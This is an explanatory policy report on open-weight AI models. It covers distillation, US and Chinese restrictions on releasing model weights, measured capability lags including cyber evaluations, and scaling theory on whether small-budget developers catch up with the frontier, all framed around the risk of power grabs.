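Nobody needs to distil a model whose weights are public. A small number of companies decide whether to publish the weights of strong models, and they change their minds. Epoch AI suggests that government strategy, chief executives' beliefs and business incentives all influence their decisions.

Meta has changed its mind twice about releasing open models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By 2025 the company was reportedly discussing whether to abandon the release of its largest Llama 4 model and build a closed one instead. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) described as even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models because only selected partners could connect their own software to it. In August Meta released a set of small open models, along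 with an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). It released Muse Spark Open in October.

Even so, Meta kept its best model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder just behind Anthropic's best public model on standard tests, and Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3, which had come out three months earlier.

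Chinese companies have also moved both toward and away from open weights. Baidu had committed to closed models, then published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. Its next major version, ERNIE 5.0, is closed. Epoch AI saw signs in early 2026 that Alibaba was also becoming less open.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners could use the model. It acknowledged that once the weights were out, it would have no control over how people used or modified the model. Z.ai has since released the weights, and the licence now requires a security review only from companies above a $10 billion threshold. The delay gave some defenders a short preparation window,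 the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available.

One company's decision can matter a great deal. Lambert calculates that without Muse Spark Open and the American start-up Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. But one willing developer is enough to supply everybody. Meta's retreat did not leave the mid-sized state without a good model, because Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing. To close this channel, every developer near the frontier would have to stop publishing weights, and each could win users by continuing while the others stopped.

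### What closed developers can do

Leading companies can make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves or selling access only to customers they trust, because followers need a model's answers to train on. This would probably work better than any other measure on the list, but it is expensive, because the companies pay for their chips partly by selling access and a rival that keeps selling will take their customers. Restricting access also means that fewer people can use the strongest models.

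Anthropic has chosen milder measures. It uses software to detect suspicious patterns in requests, such as coordinated accounts or repeated attempts to draw out the model's reasoning, and shares its findings with other developers and cloud companies. It has tightened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, which distillers often abused. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers.

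Distillation is hard to detect because a single request looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, and a busy programmer could easily send that many. Better detection will force distillers to spread their requests across more accounts. That makes collecting 100 billion tokens considerably more expensive, but may do little to stop someone who needs 4 billion.

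Distillation can also be indirect. Once a developer has published a model trained on Claude's outputs, anyone can download it and train another model on its outputs, and Anthropic will have no record of the requests. Some developers try to control this with licences. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open also apply to the model's outputs, so it is legally unclear whether another developer may train on them. DeepSeek's licence for R1 has no such restriction.

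### The American debate over open weights

Some American officials have wanted to restrict Chinese open models directly. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes an earlier proposal under which companies could host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department drafted other rules in the summer of 2025. Colleagues who feared regulation would hold back innovation blocked these efforts, but the release of Kimi K3 revived them.

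In July 2026 the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, though OpenAI was milder in public, where Brockman told Fortune (2026) that "having more models is a good thing". Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta resisted the restrictions, arguing that open models speed up innovation and cyberdefence. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money. Each side did argue for the policy that would help its business, which is a reason to examine the arguments more carefully but doesn't show that either side is wrong.

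The administration has backed down for now. It supports open models but treats covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatening companies that distil this way with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Listing would in effect bar Americans from using a company's models without a licence. In August the White House agreed a voluntary scheme in which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out interpreting it as a restriction on open models after their release.

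The US government has gone further with its own computers, ordering federal civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek's products, as Gonzalez's *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (2026) reported. The order doesn't cover private computers or personal use, and Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) notes that agencies will struggle to track DeepSeek models inside other companies' products. China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

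Even a complete American ban would have large gaps. Tom's Hardware suggests it might be nearly impossible to enforce, because people can download the weights and run them at home. More importantly for power grabs, it would bind mainly Americans. A president abroad who wanted to use Kimi K3 against the opposition could get the files from a host in China. A ban might indirectly reduce the supply of future models. Moonshot's licence is partly a way to collect money from large cloud companies, so Moonshot would have less reason to publish if it lost the American ones. But a company that publishes for prestige or on its government's advice might carry on.

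Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model, Chinese or not, into the American market if it passes tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would give developers who want American customers a reason to make their next release safer. It would do little to stop a user who has no interest in the American market from removing a model's safeguards after downloading it.

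### China's draft export controls

Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, Beijing has more influence over this channel than Washington. In July 2026, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On October 16 the government published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies.

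According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents built for defence or core government work. Other exports would need a licence. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), reports that a large model falls under the restrictions if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

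Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is large enough to fall under the draft controls. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the published version of Kimi K3 can still be exported. So can DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has fewer than 2 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 doesn't qualify for the exemption because Baidu never published it. The controls also don't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. They apply mainly when a company transfers ownership of its technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user, or installs an unpublished model on machines overseas.

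A foreign government could therefore keep using Chinese models in the two easiest ways, by downloading published ones and by sending requests to servers in China. But it might no longer be able to get its own copy of an unpublished model. That would stop some of the more worrying deals, such as a Chinese company installing its best unpublished model in a foreign ruler's own data centre, unless Beijing approved of the ruler and granted a licence.

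It is less clear what happens to models that developers have not yet published. The commerce ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need permission before it releases the weights of a model above the thresholds. If so, Beijing could block these releases without passing another law. It doesn't seem to want to yet. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16. When Lambert wrote on October 17, Moonshot had released no major model since Kimi K3 in July, but by late November it had published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

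Neither government can do anything about the copies that people already have. If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, the mid-sized state would still have Kimi K3. It could fine-tune the model, train its officials to use it better, and run more copies each year as chips got cheaper. But it would have no successor to download, so it would fall another year behind the frontier every year until it found a stronger model to distil or learned to train a strong model of its own.

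## How far behind the frontier the followers are

A government that wants an AI nobody else can switch off can do no better than the best open-weight model. The government's position relative to the leading companies and the states that host them depends partly on how far that model is behind the frontier, which researchers usually measure in months.

To find the lag, they take the follower's score and look up when the frontier first reached it. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into one measure of general ability. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on November 18. The frontier therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level by November 18 at the latest, which puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind on the day it came out. (These dates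 are less exact than they look, because the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.)

The best closed model on that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but the lag grew by only three days. A new model from a leader widens the gap in points at once but doesn't affect the lag, which grows by one day every day until a better open model appears.

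We also can't infer from a lag when the follower will reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a blog post with its own estimates, puts Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the ECI, looking back from July 2026. It also projects when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic announced on April 7. Extending the trend for Chinese models gives March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Extending Moonshot's steeper trend gives late December 2026, after about 8.6 months.

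The two figures would be equal if the lag stayed constant, so a longer forward figure is a forecast that the lag will grow. Such forecasts depend heavily on which past models the forecaster uses to draw the trend.

### Measurements of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that since 2023 open models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the scores of closed ones, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes disappeared. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

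The average gap for January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This figure is within the old confidence interval, and Epoch AI had changed its method, so it doesn't show that the leaders had pulled away. In 2025 Epoch AI averaged over scores, measuring how long open models took to reach each one, whereas in 2026 it averaged over days, which also counts the time spent waiting for the next open model.

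CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. It used nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that a model solves a task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

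CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. CAISI scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of success on a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times better odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

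Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June and was probably the best open-weight model then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), finds shorter lags using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to run Chinese models is therefore about six months behind on this index instead of three.

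Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have beaten the blog post's forecast. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), while the post had estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro does as well on the ECI as on Raschka's index, an open model passed Mythos Preview within seven months. That is very uncertain, because a different Artificial Analysis index had made Kimi K3 look too strong, putting its lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

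### Measurements of hacking ability

Hacking is one of the more direct ways AI could help someone seize power, and it is also where the lag is best documented. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the two kinds of test it uses. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. The second is a set of simulated networks, called cyber ranges, which a model has to attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

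On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, a multi-step hacking test, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Even so, open models were closer to the frontier than before, as AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

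In April 2026, however, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would repeat them. At first, Kimi K3 didn't seem to repeat them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The leading models were able to run any code they chose on the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

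Open models did make the jump later in the year. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability gives a similar result. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's score matched that of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier.

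In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described three new ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, although neither could complete the hardest range. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

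| Measurement | Follower | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models since 2023 | General ability | 3.5 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
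| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | About 6 months |
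| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, long attacks | About 5 months |

### Why one model can have four different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on The Last Ones. These figures can all be accurate because they measure somewhat different things.

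The measured gap between models depends heavily on which tests the evaluator includes. On one set of school competition problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. An average that contains many easy tests will make the two models look close. Lags also vary between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at about seven months for judging the progress of furniture assembly from photographs.

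Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests by training them on similar tasks. PortBench helps detect this because CAISI keeps it private. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, not far below GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have meant a lag of two months at most, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench involve different kinds of programming, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, Epoch AI reports the same pattern across open models generally and thinks its own figures may understate the lag for this reason.

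The gap between models tends to be wider on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose one model gets each step of an attack right 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. Over 32 steps, the better model succeeds about 52% of the time and the other about 19%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect. AISI also has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats the longer lag measured on them as weaker evidence. But someone who wants AI to run a ministry or break into an army's network needs it to do long tasks, so the lag on those is more relevant than the lag on exam questions.

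How much computation a model is allowed to use on a task can matter as much as when it was released. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes in about half of attempts. In hacking, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. At the recent rate of progress, an improvement that large would take about ten months.

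Comparisons at equal token limits are somewhat unfair to cheap models. According to AISI, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help only if some succeeded, and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually got stuck well before the end.

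Release dates add some noise to the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the older model it matched had changed. Evaluators also have to decide when two scores count as equal. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If it required the open model to have the higher score, its average lag would rise from four months to six.

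For the abilities that matter most in a power grab, a lag of about five to eight months therefore seems more believable than two or three. Most of the shorter figures come from tests that developers chose themselves or from indexes that rely on public tests.

### Are open models catching up faster?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that followers are catching up with the frontier faster than before. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a leading company introduces a new kind of ability, and uses a different set of tests for each. Open models took about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of models that reason at length. In the present era of models that carry out tasks on a computer, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Including the first era, when open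 models took longer to catch up, the paper concludes that the lag roughly halves with each era.

Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the last halving is clear only if the last era begins with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests, but they chose Opus 4.5 because experts considered it more reliable. Their method also measures how long followers take to match the model that opened an era, and the leaders may have released several better models by then. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

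Their account fits AISI's finding that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. It also suggests that the next new kind of ability could lengthen the lag again.

### Models that the leaders keep to themselves

Almost all of these comparisons use the best publicly available models, not the best models overall. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 but limited access to selected partners. The public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, only on June 9.

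Raschka counts from the release of Fable 5, which puts Ergo 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on December 1. Counting from February 24 instead gives 280 days, or about nine months. The larger figure assumes that the February version of Mythos Preview was as good as Fable 5, which outsiders can't confirm. The blog post on Kimi K3 estimates that the version Anthropic announced in April was slightly better than Fable 5.

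Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new. They put the delay between Mythos and Fable at about 114 days, while OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If the delays have stayed similar or become shorter, they can't explain why open models seem to be catching up. But the delays do mean that open models have been months further behind the overall frontier all along than the published figures show.

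Followers have unreleased models too. Moonshot's staff could use Kimi K3 before anyone could download it, so Moonshot is less far behind than the people who download its models. This difference matters when someone trying to seize power works for a developer. A faction inside a leading company could use the company's newest model, while a government trying to resist the faction with downloaded AI would be behind by the published lag plus the time the company had kept that model private.

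### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

If the frontier speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. Suppose a follower always matches the public frontier of six months earlier. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with an ECI of 159.4, and the follower would have had the equivalent of GPT-5, at 150.0, about 9 points lower. By November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* was above the earlier trend. The follower would by then have had the equivalent of GPT-5.5 Pro, still six months behind but almost 15 points lower.

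Epoch AI revises its scores as new results come in, so the exact numbers may change. They also come from only two dates, each soon after a strong release.

In hacking, for example, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, by Lyptus's measure, and open models are also about 5.7 months behind. An open model can therefore handle attacks about half as long as the leader can. As with the three developers in the earlier table, that ratio stays the same with each doubling, while the difference in length grows.

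If the doubling time halved from 5.7 months, the same lag would amount to two doublings, and the follower could handle attacks only a quarter as long as the leader's. To stay at half, the follower would have to cut its lag to less than three months.

A six-month lag could eventually mean a very large difference in ability, except on measures with a performance ceiling, where the gap does not keep growing. If AI began to do most AI research and leaders made as much progress in six months as they used to make in three years, a follower still six months behind would face opponents whose AI was ahead by what used to be three years of progress.

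## Whether developers on small budgets catch up in the long run

Measurements of the lag cover only a few years, and most of the followers are companies whose own budgets are growing. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) consider a longer period, in which one developer spends the same amount on training every year while the leader's spending grows several-fold. They argue that the small developer's "meek models" will eventually perform almost as well as the leader's.

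### A fixed budget against a growing one

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In experiments, the loss of a well-trained model follows a simple law:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

- C is effective compute, measured in operations.
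- L0 is 1.7. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below this floor.
- A is 1070 and α is 0.155. Researchers fitted both constants to the results of many training runs.

Only the first term, the excess loss, can shrink, and it shrinks slowly. Ten times more compute reduces it by about 30%, and halving it takes almost 90 times more compute. CSET described similar diminishing returns in an earlier study of AI that writes programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working programs from about 65% to 75%, but even a trillion dollars would apparently have raised it to only 90%.

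Better hardware multiplies the compute that a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.8. The model assumes that both developers benefit equally, so a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also spends about 3.6 times more each year, which gives it 14 times as much. If both start with C0, the gap in loss after t years is

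gap = A·(3.9^t·C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−α)

Suppose both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations.

| Years | Small developer's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

When the gap is widest, the leader's model typically gives the right token about 22% more probability than the other model does. After 20 years, the difference is about 1%. The paper also calculates that an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of text when the gap is widest, and about 220 after 20 years, to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better.

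The gap peaks because the leader initially benefits most from its extra spending, then has little excess loss left to remove. Writing g_h, g_a and g_i for the growth factors of hardware, algorithms and the leader's investment, the peak comes after

t = ln[ ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a) ] / (α·ln g_i)

years, which is 3.3 with these numbers. An older estimate of α, 0.057, would delay the peak to almost ten years.

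This formula contains neither A nor C0, so the wait is the same for every budget, counted from the year when that budget could train the best model in the world. That year was around 2017 for $1,000 and 2023 for the $100 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4. A mid-sized state that had spent $100 million on training every year since 2023 would have had its largest gap in loss around the middle of 2026. "Small budgets" therefore include those of some quite rich developers, as long as the budgets don't grow.

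The small developer's lag behind the leader grows by almost six months every year, even as the gap in loss disappears. After 10 years it has what the leader had after about 5, and after 20 years, what the leader had after about 10. Leading open-weight developers have done much better, staying within months of the frontier, presumably because they also spend more each year and learn from the leaders' models.

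People who only want to run a model should catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that running costs fall 9-fold a year, so a fixed budget can run a model 9 times larger each year. A model 10 times larger takes about 100 times more compute to train, so the user can soon run the largest model that exists. But someone has to publish that model or sell access to it first. The cost of running the best models has also been rising, which the calculation doesn't fully capture.

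A user can also let a weaker model reason for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000. Scores eventually leveled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget.

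### Measures with and without a ceiling

A low loss is useful only as a means to other ends. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three original authors, shows that the convergence depends on how one measures performance.

Let P(C) be a model's score on some measure when its developer has effective compute C. The score has to change smoothly and never fall as compute rises. The small developer's compute grows by a factor of a every year and the leader's by a larger factor b, both greater than 1. A meek metric is a measure on which the gap eventually closes:

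P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t → ∞

This has to hold for every choice of a, b and C0. Any other measure of this type is a mighty metric. The gap on a mighty metric never closes, though it may stay constant instead of growing.

The first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' compute grows forever, so both scores rise towards the same limit and the difference between them shrinks towards zero. The theorem covers every test scored out of 100%, and also loss with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

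The second theorem deals with measures that have no upper limit. Provided they grow in a reasonably regular way, they are meek if and only if they grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. It helps to take the logarithms one at a time:

1. The first logarithm turns the two developers' compute into t·log a + log C0 and t·log b + log C0. The difference between these grows every year, so a score that rises with log C is mighty.
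2. The ratio of the two expressions, however, settles down to log b / log a.
3. The second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, log(log b / log a). A score that rises with log log C therefore leaves a permanent gap of fixed size, which is about 0.66 with the growth rates above.

Any regular measure that grows more slowly than log log C converges. But log log C hardly grows. Multiplying compute by ten billion, from 10^20 to 10^30, raises it only from 3.8 to 4.2. It is hard to think of a useful measure that grows more slowly than that without having a limit, so in practice the classification depends mostly on whether a measure has a ceiling.

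The length of task that a model can finish has no obvious ceiling. Assume again, as for the 32-step attack, that a single mistake ruins the attempt. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the longest task it can complete with probability q has n steps, where

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

A model that errs on 1% of steps can complete a 69-step task half the time, and one that errs on 0.1% can complete a 693-step task just as often. On a test of single steps, the two models would score 99% and 99.9%, which looks like a negligible difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about long tasks generally, while noting that real models' error rates aren't constant.

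To continue the example, suppose that the error rate is proportional to excess loss and that both developers' models can initially do tasks that take a person one minute.

| Years | Gap in loss | Small developer's task length | Leader's task length | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute | None |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | About 2 times |
| 10 | 0.09 | 8 minutes | 1 hour | 7 times |
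| 20 | 0.01 | 69 minutes | 59 hours | 52 times |

With the same models as before, someone who only needs an hour's work done reliably would find the small developer catching up, while someone who wants AI to run a project for a week would find that developer falling further behind.

In this example, the leader's task length grows by about half each year. Real models have improved much faster, so the lengths aren't a forecast. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an article on estimates by the AI evaluator METR, models' time horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024.

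### Which measure fits power

In chess, large increases in computing power have gone with modest gains in rating, yet the best programs far outplay humans. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game between them. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 242 more Elo points. In July 2021 the best program had a rating of 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human had achieved. With that gap, the human would be expected to score about 2% of the points against the program.

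Suppose that two developers each start with a program as good as the world champion, and that their effective compute grows at the rates in the example. After five years, the small developer's program would be about 720 points above the champion and would score 98.4% against them, while the leader's would score 99.97%. If the aim is to beat people, the leader's extra spending makes almost no difference. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion. But if the two programs played each other, the small developer's would be almost 670 points weaker and would have about as little chance as the champion had against the best program of 2021.

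Other games follow a similar pattern. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes earlier experiments with Connect Four and Pentago in which ratings rose with the logarithm of compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. He compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins.

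In that contest, the small developer would beat the leader about 22% of the time after one year, 7% after two and 2% after three. Progress in hardware and algorithms wouldn't help it, because the leader gets the same progress, so only the difference in spending affects who wins.

However, more compute stops helping once a player reaches perfect play, as Jones's programs did on small Hex boards. Politics and war presumably offer no perfect strategy that a developer could reach.

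For some abilities that would help in a power grab, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, much as a chess program only has to reach a certain strength to beat a human. Fogelson and colleagues mention reproducing a known software flaw, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through steps towards a biological weapon. Many governments and firms could eventually train models that pass such thresholds, even if only the leader can today. Limits on chip exports would then delay them but not stop them permanently.

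Fogelson and colleagues warn that other quantities related to misuse may have no limit. An attacker can always try to hit more targets or hit them faster. If a defender is also improving its systems, the attacker has to beat the systems the defender has at the time of the attack.

This is a positional measure. It depends on two developers' abilities instead of one, so it is neither a meek nor a mighty metric. The leader can keep its positional advantage even on an ability with a ceiling, because it is always slightly closer to the ceiling. But when luck plays a large part in a contest, two almost equal competitors have almost equal chances of winning.

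Power usually involves overcoming resistance, so which measure fits depends heavily on who is resisting and what resources they have. A president who faces judges, journalists and protesters without much AI is like a chess program playing a person. A modest model may be enough, and after that a better one adds little. If the opponent is a rival state with frontier AI, the president is more like a program playing another program, and needs to keep up. Wide access to AI could therefore let many rulers dominate their own countries while leaving them unable to challenge the states that host the leading companies.

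The leader's advantage can matter even when it is temporary. Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, quotes Gundlach's co-author Jayson Lynch telling businesses to think of scale as "a short-term strategy". Gundlach and colleagues describe the years before small developers catch up as a "governance window", in which a few organisations can learn to handle powerful models safely. They add that small groups could also use those years to accumulate power. The political faction in the earlier example needed only an eighteen-month lead to take over the security services.

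### What has happened so far

The evidence that small developers are catching up is fairly weak. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the cheap models had nearly caught up by 2025. This fits the prediction for people with fixed running budgets. But many of the cheap models came from companies with very large training budgets, so this result doesn't show that a small developer could have made them.

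The same paper has less support for its claim about training. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't find out how much compute most models had used, so they used the number of weights as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing. In their theory, the gap for models with 7 billion weights peaks around 2027, but the largest gap in the data came in 2023 and 2024. They call these results inconclusive.

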